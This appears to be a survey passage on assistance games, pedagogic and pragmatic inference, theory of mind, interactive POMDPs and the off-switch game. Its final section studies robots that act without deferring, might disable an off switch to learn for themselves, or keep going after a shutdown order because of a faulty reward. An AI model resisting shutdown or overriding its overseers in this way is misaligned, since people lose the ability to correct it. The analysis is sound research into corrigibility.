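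A person who acts as if alone makes two paperclips if θ is above 0.5 and two staples if it is below. This person could make one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5, when all three options are worth 1. An assistant that expects this behaviour and sees two paperclips concludes that θ is between 0.5 and 1. The average is 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each.

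Now suppose the person knows how the assistant will respond. Two paperclips lead to a total of 2θ + 90θ = 92θ, two staples lead to 92(1 − θ), and one of each leads to 1 + 50 = 51. One of each is best if θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.446 and 0.554).

| θ | Two paperclips, then 90 paperclips | One of each, then 50 of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 46 | 51 |
| 0.52 | 47.84 | 51 |
| 0.55 | 50.6 | 51 |
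| 0.60 | 55.2 | 51 |

At θ = 0.52, making one of each lowers the person's own output by 0.04 but raises the assistant's from 46.8 to 50. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this example to prove that demonstrating a task as well as possible is not always the best way to teach it.

Once the person teaches this way, the assistant has no reason to change its responses, so the two policies are best responses to each other. Averaged over θ, the total rises only from 69 to about 69.27, because most people clearly prefer one item. An assistant that knew θ from the start would raise it to about 69.28, so teaching achieves nearly all of the possible gain.

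Another NIPS reviewer asked whether the example depends on the person and the assistant having different actions. It does, because if both had the same three options, the assistant could choose correctly every time by copying what a person acting alone had done. In general, though, their actions can be the same as long as the assistant will face a different situation from the one in which the person demonstrates.

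Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated such a case. A person steered a robot across a grid while the robot observed. The robot then started from a random square and acted alone. The reward in each square was a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features, and only the person knew the weights. The robot inferred the weights with a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which assumes that the demonstrator is noisily rational.

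A demonstrator who acted as if alone went straight to the best square and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. A teaching demonstrator instead took the path τ that maximised

φ(τ) · θ − η ‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²,

where φ(τ) adds up the features along the path, φ_θ is the total the robot would expect from a person with weights θ, and η sets the importance of matching it. In the paper's illustration, this path visits both areas of high reward. Over 500 random sets of weights, the robot lost less reward after the teaching demonstration, and its estimates were also closer to the truth on two other measures.

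The robot did best when it expected the demonstrator to be moderately rational. It learned nothing if it expected random behaviour, and if it expected perfect behaviour, many different weights predicted the same path, so the demonstrator could not show which were right. No real people took part in the experiment. The demonstrator could show only one path, and a reviewer asked whether this restriction explained the benefit of teaching.

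### Pedagogic people and pragmatic assistants

In both examples, the assistant assumes that the person acts as if alone. An assistant that expects to be taught can draw stronger conclusions. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that knows it may walk on the pavement and must learn whether it may also walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a literal person, who only does what is best for the task, is equally likely to take either route. A pedagogic person also considers what the robot will learn, and so always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed.

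Suppose the robot considers both possibilities equally likely and sees someone take the pavement. A literal robot, which expects a literal person, calculates a probability of 1 / (1 + 0.5) = 2/3 that the grass is forbidden. A pragmatic robot, which expects a pedagogic person, is certain that it is forbidden. The pragmatic robot is right if the person is teaching, but may be certain of something false if the person is literal and just happened to take the pavement.

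Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, combine pedagogic and pragmatic behaviour with the noisily rational model of the previous section. The assistant moves first at each step, and the person responds with probability

π(h | s, b, a, θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, b, h, a, θ)).

The assistant then updates its belief by b′(θ) ∝ π(h | s, b, a, θ) b(θ). The two formulas depend on each other because Q includes the value of the help the person will receive once the assistant's belief is b′. A solution is a fixed point, where the assistant's interpretation of each action matches the person's reasons for choosing it. Fisac and colleagues find these fixed points by working backwards from the last step.

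They tested this solution on simulated cooking tasks with four possible recipes. The table gives the probability that the pair made the right one.

| Person's rationality | Literal person and literal robot | Pedagogic person and pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

These simulated people followed the model exactly and always knew what the robot believed, so the figures show what the method can achieve under ideal conditions.

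A person who is trying to be understood can signal what she wants even by doing nothing. In an example from *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018), a sandwich needs two units of bread and one of meat, while soup needs one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes. The robot starts by preparing meat. A literal person may prepare bread for either meal, which leaves the robot unsure. In the optimal solution, the person prepares tomatoes if she wants soup and waits if she wants a sandwich. Someone cooking alone would lose time by waiting, but here it does not delay the meal, because the pair can prepare four units in two turns and the sandwich needs only three.

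### Agreeing on a code

Bread could have signalled "sandwich" just as clearly if both players had agreed on that beforehand. The coordinator's solution assumes such an agreement, because the coordinator gives both players their instructions before the person learns θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this assumption "clearly infeasible in reality".

Fisac and colleagues describe a person who can press a red or a blue button to ask for a red or a blue object. The natural code pairs matching colours, but the opposite code also works if both players expect it. The office-supplies game also has a reversed code. If the assistant interprets two paperclips as a request for staples, a person who cares only about staples does best to make two paperclips. The total is then 90, compared with 92 under the natural code, but neither player can improve it by changing policy alone. Two policies can therefore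 be best responses to each other without being the best pair.

People often settle on the most obvious code, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point. They can also find a code through repetition. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which the person's preference may change every round and the assistant sees only the person's action before it responds. The person repeatedly works out a joint plan from their past preferences, rarely changes it, and follows their own half. The assistant learns which responses earn the most reward and adapts when the plan changes.

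Over many rounds, their average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. The assistant must see the reward after every round, which the assistants in the earlier sections could not do. The person must also follow a particular algorithm, so the guarantee does not cover people who choose signals in their own way.

### What a literal assistant cannot learn

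Literal interpretation can prevent even a perfectly rational person from getting what they want. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) shows this with a person and a robot building one of two shapes from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The person places the third block and the robot places the fourth.

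A literal person who wants the wide shape always puts the third block at the side. One who wants the tall shape can start with either position, so they choose the side half the time. Let b be the robot's initial probability for the wide shape. After the person puts a block at the side, a literal robot's probability for the wide shape is

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b).

Lazarski and Fisac call this value an inference ceiling, because the robot's belief stays below it no matter how rational the robot assumes the person is. The robot in the grass example reached the same ceiling, since 2b / (1 + b) is 2/3 when b is 1/2.

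At b = 1/4, the ceiling is 0.5 / 1.25 = 0.4, so after seeing a block at the side, the robot still considers the tall shape more likely and puts the last block on top. If the person had put the third block on top, the robot would have been certain of the tall shape and put the last block at the side. Either move by the person leads to the tall shape, so a person who wants the wide one cannot get it. This happens whenever b is below 1/3.

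### When one round of reasoning is enough

To get past the ceiling, Lazarski and Fisac start by assuming that the literal robot sometimes makes mistakes. The person works out the best response to this robot, and the real robot interprets the person's action by assuming they reasoned this way.

The robot's mistakes matter because they can give the person a reason to prefer one move over the other. At b = 1/4, a literal robot that always chose its best action would produce the tall shape whatever the person did, so the person would have no reason to prefer either move. Suppose instead that the robot chooses its actions by the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, and that each correctly placed block has a reward of 1 and each misplaced block −1. The robot then puts its own block at the side with probability 0.40 after the person puts one at the side, and puts its own on top with probability 0.12 after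 the person puts one on top.

| What the person wants | Expected total if they use the side | Expected total if they use the top |
|---|---|---|
| Wide shape | 0.80 | −0.24 |
| Tall shape | 1.20 | 1.76 |

A rational person therefore uses the side to ask for the wide shape and the top to ask for the tall one. A robot that expects this learns the goal from the first move and completes either shape for the full reward of 2.

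One round of this reasoning is optimal under two conditions. First, the pedagogic person must have at least one best action for each goal, and no action may be best for two goals. Second, after any of these actions, the pair must still be able to earn as much reward as if the robot had known the goal from the start. No pair can do better than that, so neither player could gain by changing its policy.

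These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In the office-supplies game, many values of θ share an action and teaching can reduce the person's own output, but one round still leads to the best pair. The first condition is hard to meet when there are many possible goals, because a person with two available moves cannot show in one step which of three goals they have. Lazarski and Fisac leave for future work the case where signals reveal only part of the goal.

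The numerical results match the theory. As the person's assumed rationality increases, the literal robot's belief levels off at the ceiling, while the pragmatic robot's belief approaches certainty. With b = 1/4 and β = 5 for the person, the pragmatic robot's belief reaches about 0.86. But if the imagined literal robot makes very few mistakes, the person's two moves have almost equal value, and only an extremely rational person would reliably choose the better one. The results concern one example with two goals, and no real people took part.

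Lazarski and Fisac call the pragmatic robot corrigible because people can steer it to any goal, whatever it believed initially. A later section discusses the separate question of whether an assistant would let people switch it off.

### People who do not teach

A pragmatic assistant can misunderstand someone who isn't teaching. Milli and Dragan argue that it is therefore safer to build a literal one. They prove that, in any game with a shared reward, the possible pairs have the following order, from best to worst:

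1. a pedagogic person with a pragmatic assistant;
2. a pedagogic person with a literal assistant;
3. a literal person with a literal assistant;
4. a literal person with a pragmatic assistant.

The proof has three steps. First, the pragmatic assistant is the best response to the pedagogic person, so the pedagogic person does at least as well with it as with the literal assistant. Second, the pedagogic person does at least as well with the literal assistant as the literal person does. Third, the literal assistant is the best response to the literal person, so the literal person does at least as well with it as with the pragmatic assistant.

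The table compares the four pairs in two settings. The first column gives the chance of building the right shape when b is 1/4 and correct. The second gives success rates from a cooking simulation by Malik and colleagues, in which the people were noisily rational and the robots modeled them that way.

| Person and assistant | Blocks | Cooking |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic and pragmatic | 100% | 97% |
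| Pedagogic and literal | 75% | 75% |
| Literal and literal | 75% | 48% |
| Literal and pragmatic | 62.5% | 41% |

Both columns follow the predicted order, which shows that the literal assistant has the better worst case. Its average performance may still be lower, depending on how many people teach, so the order does not settle which assistant to build. The pragmatic assistant does better on average if more than a third of people teach with the blocks, or more than about a quarter in the cooking simulation. In another version of the simulation, where the robots expected perfectly rational people, the two assistants did about equally well, with average success rates of 77% and 76%.

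Lazarski and Fisac reply that a pragmatic assistant responds more to what people do, even if its model of them is inaccurate, and so gives them more control. The block example supports this in part. At b = 1/4, only the pragmatic assistant lets people get the wide shape. If the assistant's prior is wrong and more than a third of people want the wide shape, the pragmatic assistant does better on average even if nobody teaches.

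But people have full control only if they know how the assistant will interpret their actions. Someone who acts literally, wants the tall shape and starts at the side will get the wide one. If the prior is correct and b is below 1/3, the pragmatic assistant does better only when the share of people who teach exceeds (1 − 3b) / (1 − b), which is about 98% at b = 0.01. The reply is therefore convincing when the assistant's prior is unreliable or most people know how the assistant will interpret them, but the risk remains for people who act literally.

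Milli and Dragan used data from 60 people who had moved through grids of coloured tiles, where each of three colours was either safe or subtracted 2 points. Some participants simply collected points. The others knew that another person would learn from their path and that this learner's points would be added to their own. A simulated robot inferred from each path which colours were safe.

As predicted, the pragmatic robot did worse with literal people than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. But the literal robot did slightly better than the pragmatic robot even when people were teaching, though the difference was not statistically significant. Only 70% of the people asked to teach fitted the pedagogic model better than the literal one. In simulations with this mix, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, which was still higher than the literal robot's. The mix therefore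 explains only part of the result, and Milli and Dragan conclude that people must also differ from the model in other ways.

A pilot study by Malik and colleagues was more favourable to the pragmatic robot. Twelve people cooked on a screen with a pragmatic robot and a literal one, knowing which was which. The pragmatic robot did significantly better when there were five possible recipes, but not when there were two to four, and ten of the twelve participants preferred it. Many said they had behaved similarly with both robots, and one described choosing ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible. Most of the participants had technical backgrounds, and the tasks lasted only two turns.

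One remedy is to include whether the person is teaching in the hidden state, so that the assistant can learn it. Milli and Dragan tried a version of this by giving the robot a model that mixed literal and pedagogic behaviour. The mixed model predicted people's actions much better than either model alone, but the robot's guesses about the tiles did not improve.

They prove with an example that better predictions can even lead to worse inferences. A learner considers two values of θ equally likely and makes nine observations, of which three could have come from either value. One of the three came from the first value and two came from the second. The model that predicts the nine observations better gives each true value a probability of 1/2 in these cases, for a product of 1/8. The worse model favours the second value and gives a product of 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/27, which is higher. (The paper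 prints 8/81, which would reverse the result.)

However, the example depends on an incorrect prior. Six of the nine observations came from the second value, and if the learner had given that value a prior probability of 2/3, the better model would also have reached 4/27. The worse model did well only because its error offset the error in the prior.

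## How does an agent model others whose beliefs and aims differ from its own?

Someone who walks past a café may dislike it, or may like it but think it is closed. The models in the previous two sections mostly leave out the second explanation, because they assume the person can see the state of the world. If the person can be mistaken, a single action fits many combinations of preferences and beliefs.

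Suppose people who like a café and think it is open walk past with probability 0.1, and everyone else walks past with probability 0.9. An observer starts with even odds on whether a particular person likes the café. If the person walks past, the observer's conclusion depends on whether it assumes the person thinks the café is open.

| Probability that the person thinks the café is open | Probability that they like it, after they walk past |
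|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 |

In the last row, which might describe a public holiday, walking past reveals almost nothing about what the person likes.

The observer's estimates of the person's preferences and beliefs also become linked. In the middle row, the observer considers it 31% likely that the person thought the café was closed. If it then learns that the person likes the café, that probability rises to 69%. The observer therefore needs a joint distribution over preferences and beliefs, since two separate distributions would lose this link.

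### Inverting a POMDP

Psychologists call the ability to explain people's actions by what they want and believe theory of mind. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) gives the example of Harold, who walks to the campus library on a Sunday and finds it locked. He probably wants a book and wrongly believes that the library is open. But he might be almost certain that it is closed and need the book badly enough to try anyway. If he is carrying a book due tomorrow, he may know that the library is closed and be looking for the night drop box.

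In their model, the observer assumes that the actor is solving a POMDP. The actor has a reward function R and an initial belief b₀ about the world, and the observer can see neither. It checks each combination of the two against the actor's path:

1. It solves the POMDP for R, which shows how good each action would be at each belief.
2. It follows the actor along the path, works out what was in the actor's line of sight at each step, and updates the actor's belief accordingly.
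3. It calculates the probability of each observed action from the Boltzmann formula, using the actor's belief at that moment.

Multiplying these probabilities gives

P(b₀, R | path) ∝ P(b₀, R) × P(a₁ | b₁, R) × P(a₂ | b₂, R) × …

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning uses a similar product of action probabilities, but it assumes the actor knows the true state. Here the actor chooses each action based on its beliefs, so the observer can explain actions that would be pointless if the actor knew the truth.

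### The food-truck experiments

To test the model, Baker and colleagues made animations of a student looking for lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks visit his campus, which has only two parking spots. He can see the Korean truck from his office, but a building hides the other spot. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. People who watch this animation judge that he likes the Mexican truck best and expected to find it, although it never appears.

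The detour alone does not separate what he wants from what he believes. Suppose it adds 10 steps whatever he finds, each with a reward of −1, and he is hoping for the Mexican truck. If he expects to find it with probability p, the detour is worthwhile when

p × (value of Mexican truck − value of Korean truck) > 10.

A student with p = 0.5 would go if the Mexican truck were worth over 20 more to him, and one with p = 0.1 would go if it were worth over 100 more. The observer needs its prior to choose between these explanations. The student's return to the Korean truck also shows that he was not hoping for the Lebanese one.

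Sixteen people rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had first believed about the hidden spot. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) compared these ratings with the predictions of the full model and three rivals in 73 scenarios. In one rival model, the student always knows where the trucks are, and in another, walking takes no effort. The third uses no mental states and predicts the ratings from the direction he moves, with weights fitted to the data.

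In a second experiment, 176 people had to work out where three food carts were. They knew which carts the student preferred, but only he could see the carts, and either of his two favourites might be closed. In one scenario, he sees the cart to the north, walks west, looks at the cart there, and returns to the north. Most people concluded, as the model did, that his second choice was in the north and his favourite was in the west but closed. Had the western cart been his least favourite, he would have gone on to check the east.

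The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average ratings.

| Model | What he wants | What he believed | Where the carts are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| He knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking is free | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Direction of movement only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The 2011 paper, which appears to analyse the same sixteen people, also tested a model in which the actor's beliefs never change as he looks around. Its correlations were 0.61 for desires and 0.39 for beliefs, compared with 0.90 and 0.76 for the full model. Together, the comparisons suggest that people take into account what the actor can see, how he learns from it, and how far he has to walk.

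The evidence is weaker for beliefs than for desires, because the movement rule predicted people's belief ratings about as well as the full model did. The high correlation for desires also depends on fewer than 73 distinct cases, because the 73 scenarios fall into seven types, such as "goes straight to the near truck". Within a type, the model's predictions about desires had almost no correlation with people's ratings.

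The experiments measure agreement with human judgments about an animated figure, so they cannot show whether the same judgments about real people would be correct. Baker and colleagues suggest that people may expect others to be rational even when they are not, and an assistant that judged people the same way would make the same mistake.

Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) extend the approach to language in *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*. They use joint inference about an actor's goals, beliefs and plans to explain how people interpret statements about what someone else thinks or knows.

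### Interactive POMDPs

The observer in these experiments only watches. An agent that acts in the same world must also predict what others will do next, while they may be trying to predict what it will do. An ordinary POMDP can represent other agents only as noise in its transition probabilities, so it cannot learn anything about them. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, an article first published in 2005, put a model of the other agent into the hidden state instead. They call the result an interactive POMDP. With one other agent, it has the following parts:

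- interactive states (s, m), where s is the state of the physical world and m is a model of the other agent;
- actions a for the agent and h for the other agent;
- transition probabilities T(s, a, h, s′) and observation probabilities O(s′, a, h, o), which depend on what both agents do;
- a reward function R(s, m, a, h) for the agent, which usually depends only on the physical state and the actions.

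An intentional model describes the other agent as a rational decision maker with its own belief, reward function, actions and observation probabilities. Predicting what that agent will do requires solving its decision problem. A subintentional model predicts behaviour without attributing beliefs or aims to the other agent. The simplest one gives every action the same probability, and a more powerful one is a small machine that changes its internal state after each observation.

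Neither agent can see or directly alter the other's model. Each can change the other's beliefs only by affecting what the other observes, for example by opening a door that creaks.

After taking action a and observing o, the agent updates its belief as follows:

b′(s′, m′) ∝ Σ b(s, m) Pr(h | m) T(s, a, h, s′) O(s′, a, h, o) Oₘ(s′, a, h, w).

Here w is what the other agent observes, and Oₘ gives the probability of that observation. The sum covers all s, m, h and w for which the other agent's model changes from m to m′ when it does h and observes w. The agent has to predict the other's action and update its model of the other's beliefs for each observation the other might have made.

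### Why the nesting stops

The other agent's belief may include a model of the first agent, which includes a model of the other agent, and so on. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi stop this regress by building the models from the bottom up. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world and treats everyone else as noise. A level-1 agent also has beliefs about level-0 models of the other agent, a level-2 agent adds level-1 models, and so on. Baker and colleagues describe the observer in the food-truck experiments as a level-1 agent watching a level-0 actor.

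With unlimited nesting, the belief update is in general computable only as the limit of an endless series of approximations. A perfectly optimal agent would also need to model another agent that is modelling it, and this self-reference leads to an impossibility result similar to Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Even with finite nesting, an agent that considers up to M models at each of l levels has to solve on the order of Mˡ POMDPs, or about 1,000 for ten models and three levels. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, reduce the work by sampling beliefs at each level, but this does not reduce the large number of possible policies.

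In the finite version, as in an ordinary POMDP, the belief is a sufficient statistic and the value function is piecewise linear and convex. But an agent with a fixed number of reasoning levels may fail to predict one that reasons at more levels.

In the assistance game, an imaginary coordinator avoids the regress by giving both players their instructions in advance. Players with different aims would have no reason to accept those instructions.

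### The tiger game with two players

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate the update by adding a second player to the tiger problem. Each player receives the usual rewards for their own choices. If either player opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side. A player who listens hears growls with the usual accuracy of 0.85, and can also hear whether the other player's door creaked, with an accuracy of 0.9.

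Suppose the agent has no idea where the tiger is and knows that the other player has no idea either. It can predict that the other player will listen, because opening a door at even odds has an expected value of −45. The other player will then hear a growl on the left or the right, and their belief that the tiger is on the left will become 0.85 or 0.15. If the tiger is on the left, they will hear it there with probability 0.85, so the first row of the table below starts with 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425.

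The agent also listens, and hears a growl on the left and no creak. It multiplies each row with the tiger on the left by 0.85 and each row with the tiger on the right by 0.15. Hearing no creak makes no difference here, since the agent was already sure that the other player would listen. Dividing by the total gives the last column.

| Tiger | Other player's belief that it is on the left | Predicted probability | Probability after the growl |
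|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.85 | 0.425 | 0.7225 |
| Left | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.1275 |
| Right | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.0225 |
| Right | 0.15 | 0.425 | 0.1275 |

The agent now believes with probability 0.85 that the tiger is on the left, as it would if it were alone. It also believes with probability 0.745 that the other player thinks so.

This second belief matters because the other player may move the tiger. Suppose both players listen again and the agent hears another growl on the left, which makes it 97% sure the tiger is there. If the other player opens a door once one side leads by two growls, they will open the right-hand door next with probability 0.70 and the left-hand door with probability 0.04. The agent then listens a third time and hears a creak and a growl, both on the right. An agent that ignored the other player would treat this growl as cancelling one of the earlier two and still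 be 85% sure that the tiger was on the left. The interactive agent recognises that the tiger has probably moved, and its belief that the tiger is on the left falls to about 15%.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi also consider an agent that initially knows nothing about the other player's belief. With one step left, the other player opens a door only if they are at least 90% sure it is safe, so the agent gives each door a 0.1 probability that the other player will open it. An agent that models the other player as noise in a POMDP keeps these probabilities throughout the game. In a three-step game, the interactive agent hears one growl on the left and revises them to 0.009 for the left door and 0.025 for the right. It earns more than the agent with the noise model in games of two and three steps. In a one-step game, the two do equally well because there is no time to use the better predictions.

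### Shared, conflicting and unknown rewards

How much an agent can learn from another player's actions depends on what that player wants. Suppose neither player in a game cares what the other receives. The other player knows which door hides the tiger and can point at a door before the agent chooses.

If both players share one reward function and both know this, the other player points at the safe door and the agent opens it for a reward of 10. They can plan as a team, as in the assistance game. Decentralised POMDPs extend this planning to teams whose members each make private observations.

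If the other player is known to gain whatever the agent loses, their pointing is useless to the agent. If the agent were more likely to open a door because the other player pointed at it, the other player would point at the door with the tiger behind it. In a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only their own policy, the agent does no better than it would by ignoring the pointing.

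Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi object to relying on equilibria because there may be several, and because an equilibrium does not specify what to do if the other player departs from it. Their agent instead predicts what the other player will do and chooses its best response. According to *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013), the framework is meant to account explicitly for the limited rationality of self-interested agents.

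This approach lets an agent exploit a rival whose reasoning it models correctly, but it can fail badly. A trusting agent opens the door its rival points at, so the rival points at the tiger's door. An agent that foresees this opens the other door. A rival that expects the agent to do so points at the safe door, and the agent opens the tiger's door. Each further level of reasoning reverses the best response, so an agent that underestimates its rival by one level can lose 100.

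When the agent doesn't know what the other player wants, that player's reward function becomes another hidden part of m. Let c be the probability that the other player is an ally, and suppose a hostile player would always point at the tiger's door. The door they point at is then safe with probability c, so opening it is worth 110c − 100. The agent should trust the pointing only if c is above 0.9, the same threshold as for a belief about the tiger.

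At c = 0.8, opening the door the other player pointed at is worth −12, and the agent does better to listen first. If the growl comes from behind the other door, the agent becomes 96% sure that the other player is an ally, and opening the door they pointed at is worth about 5.4. If the growl comes from behind the door they pointed at, that confidence falls to 41%. The growl is evidence about both the tiger and the other player's aims, just as the student's path was evidence about both his tastes and his beliefs.

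The growl is useful because the other player cannot fake it. Actions that reduce a player's own reward can also be informative. A rival who walks 10 steps out of their way to suggest a false preference loses 10 units of reward, so the deception is worthwhile only if it gains them more than that. Pointing carries no such penalty, and an agent that expects every hostile player to lie can be fooled by one who points honestly until the agent trusts them. To guard against this, the agent's prior has to include players who build trust to exploit it later.

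### Making people reveal their goals

An agent can prompt others to reveal their goals instead of waiting for informative behaviour. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, September 2026) describes robots designed to create situations in which a person's next action will reveal their goal. For example, a person and a robot may have collected ingredients that would suit either a salad or a stew. The person then reveals which they are making by putting the kale in a bowl for a salad or in a pan for a stew.

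Ghose and colleagues call such a state a critical decision point. The robot has a list of possible goals and, for each one, a set of policies that a person might follow. If π_g(h | s) is the average probability of action h under the policies for goal g, the state's score is

M(s) = Σ D(π_g, π_g′), with the sum over all pairs of goals.

D measures how different two sets of action probabilities are. The robot searches a few moves ahead for actions that lead towards high-scoring states and help with its task, then takes the first action and plans again. As printed, the general algorithm adds M to a quantity that the robot minimises, which would make it avoid high-scoring states. The sign of M has to be reversed for the method to work as described.

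In the cooking task, the robot and a simulated person took turns preparing one of 30 recipes, and only the person knew which. The robot preferred actions that many recipes share, such as fetching water. These were unlikely to do harm if it had guessed the wrong recipe. Once they were done, the person had to do something more specific, which made it clearer which recipe they were preparing.

Ghose and colleagues compared this robot with three others. One chose the actions it expected to change its belief the most, and another looked for critical decision points without considering earlier actions. The third, called Bayesian Delegation, helped with whatever goal seemed most likely and did not try to learn more. A recipe took 18.7 steps on average when nobody made a mistake. The table gives the extra steps in the simulation and in two demonstrations with a real robot, where one of the researchers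 played the person.

| Robot | Simulation, average | Kale and tomato smoothie | Nut and chocolate parfait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical decision points with history | 0.70 | 1 | 3 |
| Largest change in belief | 7.02 | 7 | 8 |
| Critical decision points without history | 9.46 | 7 | 8 |
| Bayesian Delegation | 11.0 | 10 | 10 |

The first robot usually made its last wrong guess about halfway through the recipe, earlier than the others. Both parts of its objective contributed to this. When it considered only how many recipes an action suited, it took too many unnecessary steps. When it considered only the effect on its belief, it predicted the recipe poorly.

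Ghose and colleagues had to add a separate reward for information and choose its weight by hand, whereas a POMDP solver needs no such reward. Their simulated people always followed a valid recipe, and the robot's goal predictor was trained on 10,000 action sequences for each of those recipes. The results therefore show that the method works when the robot's model of people is accurate, but not how well it would work with someone who forgets an ingredient or changes their mind.

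In the second task, a game of hide-and-seek, the person had a reason to conceal their goal. A robot seeker tried to catch a hider who was following one of several secret routes. The hider made an evasive move whenever they saw the robot, then returned to their route. The robot learned to exploit this by showing itself to drive the hider towards a critical decision point, then moving out of sight to watch which way the hider went.

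This seeker caught simulated hiders faster than two other seekers in all four test environments. In a real room, with a researcher steering the hider, it needed 27 steps on average. A seeker that explored at random needed 39 more steps, and one that only tried to get close to the hider needed 24 more.

The hider concealed its route but never tried to suggest a false one. In interactive POMDP terms, the seeker faced a subintentional opponent, whose behaviour followed a script and did not depend on what it thought the seeker believed. A hider who understood the seeker's method could take a wrong turning at a critical point to mislead it. The seeker would then become more confident about the wrong route, unless its list of policies included such tricks.

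## What happens when the agent's model of the person is wrong?

The seeker in the hide-and-seek game could be fooled because its list of policies left out hiders who play tricks. The assistants in earlier sections depend on similar assumptions. If an assistant's prior, reward function or observation model is wrong, it may confidently do the wrong thing, and the person's last resort is to switch it off. A good test of an assistant with a wrong model is therefore whether it lets the person do this.

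### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a robot three options. It can act immediately without consulting the person, switch itself off, which has a utility of 0, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot tries to maximise the person's utility but doesn't know U, the utility of the action.

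Suppose U is 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 2. A person who knows U allows the action only if it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The extra 4 is the value of the information in the person's decision. In general, the robot gains

min { Pr(U > 0) E[U | U > 0], Pr(U < 0) E[−U | U < 0] }

by waiting instead of choosing the better of the other two options. The gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot considers both a good and a bad outcome possible. Even a robot that is 99% sure the action is good should wait for a perfectly informed and rational person.

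This works only because the person's decision depends on U. A robot that treated the off switch as a random event unrelated to U would gain nothing by waiting.

Suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability e. Waiting is worth 6(1 − e) − 4e = 6 − 10e, which falls to 2 at e = 0.4. If the robot believes with probability p that the action is good, waiting is worth 10p − 10e and acting is worth 20p − 10. Waiting is therefore best only when p is between e and 1 − e. The robot acts when p is above this range and switches itself off when p is below it.

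| Robot's belief that the action is good | Act at once | Wait, e = 0 | Wait, e = 0.1 | Wait, e = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 5.5 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 | 5.9 |

A robot can be right to ignore an unreliable person. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. But the robot makes this judgment using its own estimates of p, the probability that the action is good, and e, the person's error rate. Suppose the true probability is 0.6, the person errs 10% of the time, and an overconfident robot believes p = 0.95. The robot acts, expecting a payoff of 9, but gets 2 on average. Waiting would have given it 5.

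Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also analyse a noisily rational person. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from waiting is

σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows the action, π′ is the slope of π, and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because the person's decisions depend on U. For a given level of responsiveness, this gain grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second term is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it at random.

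A designer might therefore make the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants, so that it defers more. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this makes the robot less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. Its expected value is highest when its uncertainty matches the correct Bayesian posterior. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise describes how a robot must be uncertain enough to defer but certain enough to be useful.

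The game also assumes that the robot can learn about U only from the person's decision. If it had another way to learn about U, it might disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself.

### A reward function with the wrong sign

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) constructs games in which the robot's programmers may have made a mistake. On each turn, the person recommends an action and the robot decides whether to follow the recommendation. A safe action is worth 1. A risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its value is either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, the programmers get a sign wrong, and the robot believes the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ.

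The faulty robot always takes the risky action because it expects a payoff of at least 2 for every value of θ. In 5% of cases this results in the loss of 50, which lowers the game's expected value by 2.5. The other cases add at most 1.45, so the expected value is negative whatever the person recommends.

An off switch doesn't help. The faulty robot treats an order to shut down as evidence about θ, but it still expects at least 2 from going ahead and 0 from shutting down. This is consistent with the off-switch theorem, which guarantees a positive gain from waiting only if the robot considers a bad outcome possible.

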